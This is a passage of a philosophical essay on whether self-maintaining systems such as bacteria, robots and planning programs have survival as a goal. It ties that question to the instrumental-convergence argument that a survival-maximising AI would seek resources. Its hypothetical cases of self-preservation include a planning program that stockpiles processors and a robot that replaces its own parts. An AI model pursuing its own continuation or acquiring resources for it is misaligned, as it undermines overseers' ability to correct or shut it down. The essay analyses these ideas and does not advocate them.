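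They also hold that a self-maintaining system, unlike a chess robot, cannot abandon its norm and continue to exist. This claim is about metabolism, not what an organism wants. A hunger striker may have given up survival as an aim, yet her cells keep maintaining themselves for weeks.

Finally, self-maintenance does not require comparing outcomes. The bacterium's channels open because the membrane has stretched, whereas the planning program has to score at least two plans.

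Setting one's own norm, needing to keep that norm in order to exist, and comparing outcomes can each hold without the others. A runner who compares several training plans and chooses one sets her own norm, but she can abandon it and live on. A delivery robot whose owner will scrap it if it ever stops delivering cannot abandon its norm and go on existing. It may compare dozens of routes, but the norm is its owner's. A thermostat compares no outcomes, gets its target from the householder, and would survive losing it.

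| | Norm comes from its own activity | Cannot drop the norm and go on existing | Compares no outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes |
| Runner with a training plan | yes | no | no |
| Delivery robot under threat of scrapping | no | yes | no |
| Thermostat | no | no | yes |
| Planning program | no | no | no |

Of the three, the absence of comparison is the most useful against the argument that a persistence-only agent would seek resources. The origin of a goal doesn't affect that argument, which takes a goal as given. Omohundro's chess robot got its goal from its designers, but it would have the same reasons to seek money if it had taken up chess by itself. A norm can also be an objective even if the system cannot drop it. Ring and Orseau's survival agent maximises a utility function, but it counts any change to its code as the end of its survival, so by its own criterion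 it cannot give up its goal and live. A system that scores no futures, however, lacks the chess robot's reason for seeking money. Whether the argument applies to self-maintenance therefore depends largely on whether something can follow a norm of survival, and do so well or badly, without comparing outcomes.

### A simulated cell that follows a norm

Barandiaran and Egbert simulated such a thing. They thought Di Paolo's definition was on the right track but hard to measure, because he had not specified how close to the boundary of viability counts as close enough. They also complained that modellers either set the limits of viability by hand and studied behaviour, or derived the limits from a metabolism without studying how behaviour relates to them.

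Their metabolism has two quantities. A is the concentration of autocatalysts, chemicals that promote their own production, and it stands for all the working chemistry of the cell. F is the concentration of food. Two units of A and one of F combine to make three of A, the reaction can also run backwards, and A decays into waste. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, A changes at the rate

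0.5 × F × A² − 0.075 × A³ − A.

The terms stand for production, the backward reaction and decay. If F stays at 1.4 and A is 3, the rate is 6.3 − 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.3, so A grows until it settles at 7.57. If A is 1 instead, the rate is 0.7 − 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.4, so decay exceeds production and A falls to zero. The dividing line between these two outcomes is at an A of about 1.76. If F stays below about 1.1, A falls to zero wherever it starts. These limits follow from the reactions, and Barandiaran and Egbert did not add them separately.

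A living cell can then be in one of three regions:

- In the viable region, it will stay alive if the food supply stays as it is.
- In the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless the food supply improves. (This is a narrower use of "precarious" than the usual one.)
- In the terminal region, it will die whatever happens, because food cannot get into the cell quickly enough to save it.

For every state in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert draw an arrow showing the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to the viable region in time. They call these arrows together the normative field. A cell with little food but plenty of A has a short arrow because it has time, while a cell short of both has a long one. There are no arrows in the viable region, so the norm there only forbids decline and does not require the cell to become any safer.

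Barandiaran and Egbert then let the cell swim, modelling its movement on the bacterium *E. coli*. It goes straight while the food concentration is rising and otherwise turns in a random direction, and its measurements contain random error. They released three cells at different distances from the richest spot. One moved slightly the wrong way before heading for the food, but by then its A had fallen to about 2 and it died. Another started in the right direction, swam away for a while, turned back, reached the viable region, left it and returned for good. The third also survived.

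On their definition, a cell follows the norm to the extent that the effect of its behaviour correlates positively with the normative field, or roughly, to the extent that it moves along the arrows. If the correlation is negative, the cell is acting against the norm. By this measure, the cell that died was following the norm towards the end, but too weakly, and one of the survivors had twice failed to follow it. An observer can therefore tell bad luck from bad behaviour, which would be impossible from a record of deaths alone.

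The cell has no encoded goal. Its swimming mechanism registers only whether food has just increased. It has no access to A, to the boundary of the viable region or to the arrows, which an observer calculates by asking what would happen to the cell under different food supplies. Barandiaran and Egbert write that "norms are not mechanisms operating on the system" and deny that norms have any causal effect.

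This makes the model a good example of norm-following without comparison, but its makers acknowledge a weakness, which is that the cell follows its norm blindly. Climbing towards food serves the cell only because more food is always good for its particular metabolism. If the same mechanism were connected to a metabolism that the food poisoned, the cell would still swim towards the food and die, even though its norm had reversed. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), which examines this model and two others, develops this criticism by proposing that behaviour is normative only if the organism's present sensitivity to better and worse helps to guide it. People's behaviour around radiation does poorly on this test, since they ought to avoid lethal doses but cannot sense them.

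Barandiaran and Egbert suggest making the cell's swimming depend on A as well as F, so that the state of its metabolism affects what it does. They cite experiments in which many species of bacteria behave this way. Such a cell would be less blind to its own condition, but it still would not compare outcomes. They do not claim that their simulated cell is a full agent, and they concede that a single self-promoting reaction may not be enough to make a biological individual.

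### Ordinary goals within self-maintenance

Animals pursue goals, such as finding something to drink, so a theory that says self-maintenance is not a goal has to explain how it relates to the goals animals do have. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama propose that goals are constraints on behaviour. They limit or bias what an animal does next, as the slope of a surface biases where a ball rolls. The ball tends towards the bottom of a valley, which mathematicians call an attractor, without needing anything inside it that encodes the destination.

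Barandiaran and Rama recognise that a state is not a goal merely because a system ends up in it. If it were, nothing could ever fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. Goals also disappear once an animal reaches them, whereas the state a system settles into remains. They therefore require that an animal begin goal-directed behaviour in relation to the goal, and that it compensate for disturbances or try another way when it meets an obstacle. If it stops without success, this has to have consequences, such as a further attempt.

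Goals are nested in this account. Its example is a guest at a party who wants a ginger ale in a favourite glass. She looks in the refrigerator and the pantry, tries a shop, and finds the drink in a café. Then she searches the kitchen for the glass. Each search is a means to the drink, and the drink is a means to something broader, such as feeling at ease among friends. The highest goal is to maintain the whole web of habits that makes her who she is. This web is a different "self" from the metabolism that a bacterium maintains, though it depends on a metabolism.

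Barandiaran and Rama call this overall self-maintenance the "main goal" of the system, but they differ from decision theorists about how the goal works. The term can look like a concession, since Omohundro and Bostrom also describe a main goal with means below it. But Barandiaran and Rama write that goals need not be explicitly encoded, and that no single node in the network of behaviours stands for self-maintenance. The guest doesn't consult that goal when she moves on from the refrigerator to the pantry. She does so because the refrigerator was empty, and she can try the next place after a failure without scoring all the places in advance.

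Barandiaran and Rama complicate the example, though, by adding that someone who wants ginger ale would not go to any lengths to get it, and might prefer the iced tea in the fridge. These sound like the preferences that decision theorists rank. Perhaps competing tendencies balance out without any scores. But the example of a bacterium does not show that this happens in people, who can deliberately compare a shop with a café, so the claim about people needs a separate argument.

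López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, split up the territory in a way that helps here. They distinguish four conditions that biologists and philosophers often treat as one:

- Autonomy means that a system regenerates, from within, the structures that constrain its own processes, while taking in matter from outside.
- Goal-directedness is maintenance with a bias towards viability.
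- Agency begins when the system anticipates, and adjusts its dealings with the environment in the light of possible futures.
- Open-endedness means that the system can rebuild the very norms and variables that define its future viability.

They regard persistence as too weak a test for agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. On their terms, a cell that only corrects its drift towards death is goal-directed but not yet an agent. This use of "goal" again includes self-maintenance, so the dispute cannot be only about the word.

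Their distinction also limits how well the bacterium can model a persistence-only *agent*. If agency requires anticipation, such an agent is sensitive in some way to what may happen to it. Anticipation need not involve a utility function, since a cell might prepare for a drought whenever the water turns salty without representing the drought. But the more finely a system adjusts its behaviour to alternative futures, the harder it is to argue that it compares no outcomes.

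### Whose good is it?

Another objection comes from García-Valdecasas, who argues that something has a purpose only if it acts for the good of a beneficiary, and that theories of self-production never identify one. He gives the example of three kinds of molecule, where A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The set produces itself, but nothing benefits, because the new molecules of A are different molecules from the old ones and "the set" is an abstraction. If self-production were enough for purpose, a chemical reaction in a flask would have a purpose.

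Maturana and Varela held that the reaction in the flask is not autopoietic because it does not make its own boundary. The flask exists independently of it. García-Valdecasas finds this arbitrary. Varela himself had insisted that the process matters, not the materials, so it is unclear why a physical wall should matter so much.

A later school, which includes the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, defines a living system by how its parts depend on each other, without requiring a wall. Each part channels the flow of matter and energy in a way that helps maintain other parts, and lasts only because they do the same for it. The system's activity can then explain why it exists, since that activity keeps it in existence. García-Valdecasas replies that this shows only that one thing is a necessary condition of another. A heart is necessary for blood circulation, but also for heart attacks,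 and nobody thinks that hearts are for heart attacks.

The example is weaker than it looks. Barandiaran and Rama write that pumping is the heart's function because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on it to maintain themselves. No organ depends on heart attacks in this way. The mutual dependence of the parts therefore distinguishes a function from a mere effect, and the obvious candidate for the beneficiary is the whole organism. García-Valdecasas would say that parts may support each other without forming a whole, and that these theorists assume the whole without arguing for it.

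García-Valdecasas prefers a theory by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Self-organising processes tend to use up whatever drives them, as a candle flame uses up its wax, so Deacon imagines two that restrain each other. In one, molecules catalyse each other's production. In the other, a by-product of that catalysis assembles into a shell, like that of a virus. The shell closes around the catalysts before they have used up all their ingredients, and the reaction stops. If the shell breaks where ingredients are available, the reaction starts again and a new shell forms. García-Valdecasas takes the beneficiary to be the integrity of the whole that these two processes form.

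Moreno and Mossio could say nearly the same about a cell, so the two sides seem to disagree more about what holds a whole together than about whether it can benefit. Deacon's particle, like the bacterium, does not compare outcomes. Even if García-Valdecasas is right that purpose requires a beneficiary, a self-maintaining system need not be a survival maximiser.

### A robot that replaces its own parts

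The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* that a fairly ordinary machine could be autopoietic. If only organisms could be, the theory would imply little about artificial agents except that they do not qualify. Schwitzgebel was responding to people who argue that AI systems cannot be conscious because they do not produce themselves, but his example is just as relevant to goals.

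He imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards the light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault in its left leg, it orders a new part, scans it on arrival, and either installs it or rejects it as incompatible. If one of its three processors fails, it ejects that one and runs on the other two until a replacement comes. It also finds and mends cracks in the plastic shell that separates it from its surroundings.

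The obvious objection is that the robot buys its parts instead of producing them. Schwitzgebel answers that people cannot make their own vitamins either, and sometimes order them online. He adds that the robot might assemble each leg from three components. Another objection is that a cell renews itself all the time, while the robot does so only when something breaks. He replies that the robot could be put in an acidic environment, where it would have to keep relacquering its shell. A human body also maintains itself at several levels at once, from its cells and organs to the whole body, but he sees no reason why autopoiesis should require more than one.

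Those who draw a sharp line between organisms and machines can appeal to the origin of the norm. According to Barandiaran and Egbert, the norms of artificial systems have so far always come from a designer, a user or an observer. Engineers decided which parts count as compatible with Schwitzgebel's robot, and presumably someone built it for a reason. But Barandiaran and Egbert ground an organism's norms in its present organisation, not its history. By that standard, the engineers' part in the robot's past should not count against it, since the robot falls apart if the power fails now, whatever they intended.

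A better reply is that the robot relies on outside manufacturing more than any cell does. A bacterium makes its own enzymes from simple nutrients, while the robot only plugs in finished processors. Most of the production takes place in a network that the robot does nothing to maintain. This difference is real, but it is one of degree, and an engineer could reduce it by having the robot make more of its own parts.

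The supposed alternatives can also occur together in Schwitzgebel's robot. If someone installed the planning program in it, the robot would score its plans by its chance of still being in one piece in a year. Its norm would come from its own activity at least as much as before, and it would cease to exist if it stopped maintaining itself. But it would also compare outcomes, and it would have as much reason as any other survival maximiser to stockpile processors.

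## The view that survival is an end without being an objective

The philosopher Philippa Foot accepted that honeysuckle grows upwards to get to the light, but thought it "fanciful" to say that the plant is trying to reach it. According to Woodford's *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* (2016), Foot held that an activity can serve a purpose that the organism itself does not have. For example, flying south serves to bring birds to insects, whether or not any bird has that aim.

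On the middle view, a bacterium that closes a tear in its membrane does so for the sake of survival, although nothing in the bacterium represents survival. Maturana and Varela thought that such purposes belong only to an observer's description, while defenders of the middle view think the purposes are real. But these defenders do not infer, as a decision theorist might, that the bacterium ranks its options by their effect on its survival.

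### Ho's argument that survival is the only end

In *Survival is the Ultimate End*, Ho (2017) assumes that living things have natural ends and asks what these are. Aristotle and his modern followers, the neo-Aristotelians, hold that a living thing's end depends on its species, so an oak should grow deep roots and a rabbit should have four legs. Ho imagines a rabbit, Mrs Muff, who grows wings. If the wings help her find food faster, they are good for her, even though they violate the norms for rabbits. A neo-Aristotelian could revise those norms or assign Mrs Muff to a new species, but the only reason to do either is that one has already seen that the wings are good for her. Ho concludes that people construct species norms from what they observe to be good for individuals, so the norms cannot explain why those things are good.

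To find out which ends are left, Ho imagines a single living thing, without feelings, in an otherwise empty universe. It has no species, because there is nothing to group it with. Ho thinks that because it is alive, it still has an end, which is to survive. He then adds a speck of dust, and later a second living thing, which he places trillions of light years away and then right beside the original. None of these changes seems to give the original a new end.

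Suppose a living thing starts building pyramids out of asteroids, and its body is well suited to the work. Ho denies that this makes building pyramids one of its ends, and he thinks the same about reproduction. Organisms on Earth have reproduced for billions of years, but life could have gone differently, and Ho holds that a living thing's end does not depend on facts outside it.

This argument works better against helping others than against reproduction. A cell that divides needs no partner, and its ability to divide is as much a fact about the cell as its metabolism is. Ho can say that a thing could be alive without this ability, but that shows only that survival is the one end all living things share, and some of them could still have other ends. Survival also depends on outside facts, such as whether there is food. Ho deals with this by distinguishing having the end from the form that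 survival can take, but a defender of reproduction could draw the same distinction.

Ho uses "survival" to mean self-sustenance, the process by which a living thing as a whole keeps itself going. This process has no fixed form, since hearts and lungs merely serve it and other parts could replace them. It can also include more than the bare minimum needed to stay alive. Ho says that if someone removed every part of Mrs Muff that she could live without, and she then grew one new cell, growing that cell would be as much a part of her survival as everything else going on in her.

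Ho also denies that survival means health or a long life. Builders aim at a house, which is separate from the activity of building, but surviving has no separate product, so "survival is its own end". He therefore thinks there is no theoretical answer to whether a living thing should have two arms or three, or live for ten years or a million. A vet who could give Mrs Muff either a second heart or a pair of wings would have to rely on intuitive judgement, whereas a survival maximiser's utility function would rank the two operations. But Ho also says that some changes "promote" survival, and it is hard to see what this could mean except that they raise Mrs Muff's chance of staying alive or lengthen her life.

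### The neo-Aristotelian reply

Foot thought that every living thing has three ends: development, self-maintenance and reproduction. Rosalind Hursthouse lists four ends: survival, the continuation of the species, pleasure and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the social group. She holds that a species' complexity determines which of these apply to it. Both philosophers include survival but deny that it is the only end.

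Michael Thompson, whose work Foot drew on, argues that nobody can describe what an organism is doing without relating it to a kind of life. Chewing and swallowing count as eating only because of the part they play in how such animals nourish themselves. Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, discusses Thompson's example of a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself that forms by a cosmic accident. Thompson thinks nothing would settle whether the copy's left arm was an arm or a horribly deformed wing. If Thompson is right, Ho's solitary living thing has no identifiable parts or activities, and it is unclear what its survival would consist in. Ho replies that we understand his examples without difficulty. That is fair for Mrs Muff, because readers already know about rabbits and wings, but they know nothing about the solitary thing except that it is alive.

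Neo-Aristotelians also argue that survival alone does not distinguish a good feature from a lucky one. In an example that Moosavi adapts, a hunter spares a tiger because the fur on its face reminds him of his mother. The fur saves the tiger's life, but it isn't a good feature the way sharp eyesight is. Foot and Thompson can explain the difference, because tigers in general have sharp eyesight in order to hunt, while nothing similar is true of the fur.

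But Moosavi also describes a real animal much like Mrs Muff. In 1942, the morphologist E. J. Slijper reported on a goat born without forelegs. It developed enlarged hind legs, a curved spine and an unusually large neck, learned to hop, and lived for a year before dying in an unrelated accident. Its curved spine was a defect by the norms for goats, but it helped the goat stay upright and move. Moosavi concludes that the standard should come from facts about the individual, including what would happen to it in other circumstances. Accepting this means accepting Ho's objection to species norms but not his conclusion, since an individual could have several ends of its own.

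Woodford doubts that organisms have any single ultimate end. He argues mainly against Darwinians who think reproductive success is that end. Warblers leave New Hampshire in August to find insects, and he thinks this explanation is already complete. In his view, asking what all of an organism's activities are ultimately for is asking for "one rationale too many".

The same objection applies to survival. Ho would answer that finding insects matters only because it keeps the warbler alive. But eating, flying and keeping warm all support one another, and the warbler survives as long as they continue. "Survival" may therefore be a name for the whole pattern of these activities rather than a further purpose they serve.

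### Spinoza, Nietzsche and Jaeger

In his *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza wrote that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persevere in its being. He identified this striving with the thing's actual essence, so survival is not an aim that a thing adopts after it comes to exist. His view resembles the middle view in treating self-preservation as basic but not as a plan. However, he would not have called self-preservation a natural purpose, because he denied that nature acts for purposes.

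Spinoza argued that only an external cause can destroy a thing, because nothing in the thing's own essence could. He therefore had to say that people who kill themselves are overcome by causes outside their own nature. A candle that burns itself up seems a simpler counterexample, unless the flame counts as external to the candle.

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that Spinoza had mistaken an effect for a drive. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he wrote that a living thing seeks above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only one of the most frequent indirect results. On this view, a cell persists because it takes in food and grows, but persisting is not its aim in doing so.

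Ho reverses this order and treats growth as a form of self-sustenance. He argues that we can imagine a living thing that never grows, but not one that doesn't sustain itself. Like Freestone, Ho treats a precondition as a purpose. His argument shows only that growth requires self-sustenance, so it doesn't refute Nietzsche.

Organisms whose own activity kills them are a better test. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. Nietzsche could say they are spending their strength, and Foot could say they are reproducing. Ho would have to say they are acting against their only end, which is hard to believe because this behaviour is so typical of their lives.

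Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that organisms are agents because they manufacture themselves. This is close to Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis, but unlike them, Jaeger thinks that organisms have goals. He calls continuing to exist an organism's "primary intrinsic goal", and says that having this goal requires neither cognition nor intention. So a theorist can hold both that self-maintenance makes an organism what it is and that survival is its goal.

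Jaeger adds that organisms need predictive models to survive, but he uses the term broadly enough to include the mechanism that makes a bacterium swim towards food. Such models need not represent anything. He also argues that algorithms are not agents, because their goals come from people. By this standard, the planning program does not have survival as its own goal, but a bacterium does, even though it scores nothing.

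In a footnote, Jaeger allows for exceptions. Some organisms sacrifice themselves for offspring or other relatives, and some people kill themselves, though he says it takes considerable effort to subvert the instinct to survive. If a honeybee dies after stinging an intruder, the sting may well have had a purpose, but not the bee's survival. Jaeger's "primary" goal is therefore not the only one, which puts him closer to Foot than to Ho.

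### Constitutive aims and the shmagent

If a living thing has survival as an end just because it is alive, one can ask why that end should matter to a living thing that can choose. Philosophers of action have debated a similar question about agency. Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman are constitutivists, who derive norms from what it is to act. Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself, and Velleman holds that action aims at intelligibility, roughly doing what makes sense to oneself. On both views, everyone who acts has the aim in question, just as everyone who plays chess aims at checkmate.

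Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, describes an objection by David Enoch. If a building is about to collapse, a chess player inside it should leave, whatever the best move on the board is. The aim of chess gives her reasons only if she has a reason to play. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that constitutivists say every agent has. When constitutivists point out that he is not really acting, the shmagent says he is perfectly happy with that and asks why he should be an agent.

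Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that agency differs from chess because nobody can step outside it. A person can stop playing chess and ask whether to continue, but asking whether to be an agent already involves asking for reasons and weighing them, which is something agents do. A shmagent who takes part in the argument is therefore an agent. If he merely makes the right sounds, he poses no threat to constitutivism.

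Enoch suggests that the shmagent might instead take part in agency without accepting its aims as his own. Ferrero replies that someone forced at gunpoint to play chess can move the pieces without really playing, but that pretending to be an agent is itself acting, so anyone who pretended to be an agent would be one.

Silverstein thinks that Enoch is wrong, but not because agency is inescapable. People escape it whenever they fall asleep. They may have to act in order to stop acting on purpose, but he also has to do something in his office in order to leave it, and "My office is not Alcatraz." He distinguishes two versions of the shmagent's question:

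- An agent can ask whether to remain one, for example when choosing between a local and a general anaesthetic, or deciding whether to jump on a grenade to save comrades. The constitutive norm answers this question, and the answer may be no. If action aimed at pleasure, for instance, and pursuing pleasure too deliberately spoiled it, an agent might do best to stop deliberating.
- A non-agent cannot sensibly ask for a reason to become an agent, because it cannot do anything for a reason. Nobody wakes up for a reason.

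*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* likewise concludes that agency can give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. Silverstein's answer depends on the claim that only things capable of reasoning can have reasons. Enoch seems to reject this claim, and someone who agrees with him will still think the non-agent's question makes sense.

### Whether survival can be a reason for choosing

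Suppose a woman asks why she should go on living. If Ho is right, survival is her ultimate end. But she can weigh reasons without aiming to survive, just as the soldier who jumps on the grenade acts for a reason other than his own survival. So her question does not undermine itself in the way Ferrero says the shmagent's does. Her metabolism keeps her alive while she thinks, but it does not set the standard for good thinking. Even if Ferrero and Silverstein have answered Enoch, then, they have defended the norms of agency, not a norm that comes from being alive.

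These answers help only if survival is the aim of acting as well as of living. This could be true of a persistence-only agent that reasons about what to do. Its norm could never give it a reason to end its existence, but might give it a reason to suspend its agency. For example, a program whose goal is to be running in a year might do best to stop planning for six months to save power.

Being unable to violate a norm is different from ceasing to exist as a result of violating it. This difference matters for the argument that survival must guide an organism's choices because the organism cannot violate the norm of survival. If the norm is simply "exist", an agent complies for as long as it exists, and after that there is no agent left to violate it. Ferrero mentions a similar worry about constitutivism, that it might allow only perfect agents to exist and so leave no room for criticism. If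 the norm is instead "do what keeps you in existence", an agent can violate it. For example, a cell that fails to close a tear violates this norm before it dies.

A norm can guide an agent's choices only if the agent can violate it, because otherwise the agent has nothing to choose between. But if violating a norm would end the agent's existence, that gives the agent a motive to comply only if it cares about existing, or about something that requires it to exist. The coffee robot, for example, accepted its own destruction for a better chance of delivering the cup.

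Ho fills this gap by assuming that living things with the power of choice should choose to pursue their ultimate end, which he says is survival. He acknowledges in a note that some will object to deriving what a thing should do from its end, and says he is assuming sympathy with the project of finding norms in the nature of life. Even with this assumption, his argument concerns what such things should choose, not what they do choose.

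On the middle view, survival can explain an agent's other goals even if the agent does not consider survival when deciding what to do. In a companion draft on human well-being, Ho (2017) argues that the many things we take to be good for people are good because they help people survive. Yet someone who visits a friend does not usually do it to live longer. Similarly, a warbler might be able to feed at a rich site near a hawk's nest or at a poorer, safe one. If it responds only to the number of insects, it will go to the rich site even when this lowers its chance of survival. Survival may explain why warblers look for insects, but this warbler does not consider survival when choosing between the sites.

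The argument that an agent whose end is survival will seek resources as a means to it must therefore also assume that the agent represents its own survival and chooses between options by how they affect it. This is true of the planning program but not of the warbler. The warbler might still gather resources to help it find insects, but it would have no reason to protect its life when finding insects did not require it.

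## Whether acting as if one wanted to survive is having that goal

The bacterium and the planning program both act as if they wanted to survive, but on the middle view only the program has survival as an objective, because only the program represents its survival. Economists who identify preferences with dispositions to choose would reject this distinction. On their account, two systems that would make the same choices in every situation have the same preferences, whatever happens inside them.

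### What a representation theorem shows

A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, a simpler mathematical object describes them all. In the standard example, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, that object is a utility function. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and can be mixed into infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to predict every choice.

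One can read the utility function as a summary of the agent's choices. If the agent prefers A to B, an observer gives A the higher number. It would then be circular to say that the agent chose A because A had more utility, since having more utility just means that the agent would choose it.

One can also read the function as a cause of the program's behavior. The planning program stores a 1 for running and a 0 for not running, multiplies them by probabilities, and acts on the results. If a programmer swapped the two numbers, all of the program's choices would reverse at once, and it would start looking for ways to get itself switched off. Nobody could do this to a bacterium, because no part of it stores the value of being alive. A biologist could disable the proteins that gather at a tear, but the cell would go on feeding, pumping and dividing as before.

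The theorem is compatible with both readings. Inferring from the bacterium's behavior that survival is its goal therefore requires the further premise that having a goal consists in making choices that fit it. This premise is a problem because almost anything fits some goal.

### The stone that stays where it is

Suppose a stone gets a utility of 1 for every second it stays where it is and 0 for every second it is anywhere else. It lies still, so it gets the highest possible total. One could equally say that it maximises its time in existence, since it never does anything to shorten that time.

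We can construct such a function for any system by listing what it would do after every possible history, then assigning a utility of 1 to each action on the list and 0 to every other action. The system then maximises its total utility. This works even for a robot whose motors are wired to a random-number generator. Each of its movements is optimal according to some utility function, but nobody would expect the robot to stockpile spare parts to keep itself running.

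Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point against an argument about advanced AI that starts from "coherence arguments", such as the one about the traveller who wastes energy by going round in circles, and concludes that a competent agent must pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs Shah's reply from two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

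According to the comment, this is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence still pushes agents towards it. The traveller's case suggests how this might happen. If she would rather not waste her energy, she has a reason to make her preferences coherent. But only someone who already cares how things turn out has this reason, so it can't settle whether a bacterium cares about anything.

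The traveller's case also shows where the triviality comes from. Her preferences run in a circle only if Memphis is the same outcome every time she gets there. If "Memphis after Chicago" and "Memphis after New York" count as different outcomes, an observer can say that she enjoys the round trip. The axioms exclude some patterns of choice only after someone has limited what counts as an outcome.

Every system trivially maximises something, but not every system maximises its own chance of existing next year. An agent that takes a 60 per cent chance of survival when it could have had 80 per cent isn't maximising that chance, and neither is the random robot when it twitches off a table. The stone does maximise it, but only because it has no alternatives. So the triviality problem defeats the inference from "its behaviour fits some utility function" to "it has a goal", but leaves open a more demanding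 inference, from "its behaviour fits this particular function across many real alternatives".

### Treating organisms as agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that whether something has goals depends on how well we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this the intentional stance and distinguished it from the physical stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from its constitution and the laws of physics. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises his view as, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only facts about how well an observer can model it as one. If Dennett is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a bacterium really wants to survive once we know how well that description predicts its behaviour.

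Biologists routinely take something like the intentional stance. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha calls this "agential thinking". His main case is a biologist who describes an organism as though it had an aim, such as staying alive or leaving offspring. He distinguishes this from a second type, in which the biologist treats natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among variants. The two types are easy to confuse. Someone who says that the warbler's taste for insects is "for" survival may mean that the warbler is pursuing survival, or that selection favoured warblers with this taste because more of them survived.

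According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha also holds that agential thinking is appropriate only for things with unity of purpose, meaning that their parts and activities serve a single overall goal. Organisms usually meet this condition, while genes and groups usually don't. But the unifying goal is to enhance fitness, which is not the same as survival. A salmon that swims upriver to spawn and die shows great unity of purpose on this account, but it does very badly at maximising its survival. So even if acting as if one had a goal were enough for having it, the goal of most organisms would be fitness, with survival as a means.

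According to the University of Bristol's description, the final third of the book is about whether biologists' fitness-maximising organism corresponds to the utility-maximising agent of rational choice theory. If it does not, a biologist could be right to treat an organism as an agent even though its choices violate that theory's axioms.

Gardner (2019), in a response to Okasha, argues that biologists need the idea of an agent to say that a trait has an optimum. A trait can have an optimum without being at it, and Gardner thinks that the optimum can only be whatever best achieves some agent's goal. He adds that people are much better at solving logical problems when the problems are about agents with goals. This second point is a good reason for biologists to think in terms of agents, but it concerns the minds of biologists. His first point seems too strong. A soap film stretched across a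 wire frame settles into a shape with no more area than any nearby shape, and a mathematician can define that minimum, and say how far a disturbed film is from it, without supposing that anyone wants it.

### Prediction and compression

One way to rule out the stone is to attribute a goal only if the goal predicts what the system will do when circumstances change. If the stone's goal were to stay at a certain spot, it would return when someone moved it, but it doesn't. Revising the goal to "stay wherever it happens to be" predicts nothing beyond what mechanics already predicts. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* describes a related idea from AI research, that a goal-directed system should adapt well to unfamiliar settings.

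Another restriction is to attribute a goal only if it describes the behaviour more economically than a mechanical account does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They define a device as something one describes by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent as something one describes by the function it optimises. Three of Dennett's examples show the contrast:

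- If a falling stone "wants to reach the ground", one still has to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. Newton's laws give the path directly.
- A thermostat is a borderline case. "If it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.
- The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" takes a few words.

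Orseau and colleagues start with even odds that a system is an agent or a device, then calculate the probability of its behaviour under each kind of description. If the behaviour has a probability of 0.02 under the agent descriptions taken together and 0.001 under the device descriptions, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001), or about 95 per cent.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, and the possible devices chose each move based on their last move and whatever was in front of them. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to 1 that it was a device. The method also classified a triangle as a device when it just turned whenever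 it met a wall. Another triangle took an inefficient route, using 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, but the method still classified it as an agent because the route was hard to explain in any other way.

Whether an observer classifies something as an agent or a device can depend on the observer's assumptions. One triangle headed for a balloon, then changed course and went to another. The observer classified it as an agent when allowing for changes of goal, and would otherwise have classified it as a device. Survival was not among the four goals the observer considered, so the observer could not have classified any triangle as pursuing it.

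A subtler difficulty is how to measure the length of a description. A device description can include a general planning program followed by a goal for it to pursue. If computing time is ignored, describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more than a fixed amount of extra text, which limits the advantage of the agent description. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing device descriptions for computing time. But agent descriptions are not penalized for the time spent planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent, and they suggest counting the length of each goal twice to compensate. These choices are reasonable for an engineer, but they leave the boundary between agents and devices partly up to the observer, as Dennett would expect.

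Any single response of a bacterium, such as opening a channel when its membrane stretches, has a short mechanical description, but a list of all its responses would be much longer than "it does whatever keeps it alive." The shorter description wrongly implies, for example, that a bacterium will avoid a poison its ancestors never met, when it may well swim into it. Under Orseau and colleagues' method, each wrong prediction lowers the probability of the description behind it. The method might therefore classify a bacterium as a survival-seeking agent in its usual surroundings but as a device in a laboratory full of new chemicals.

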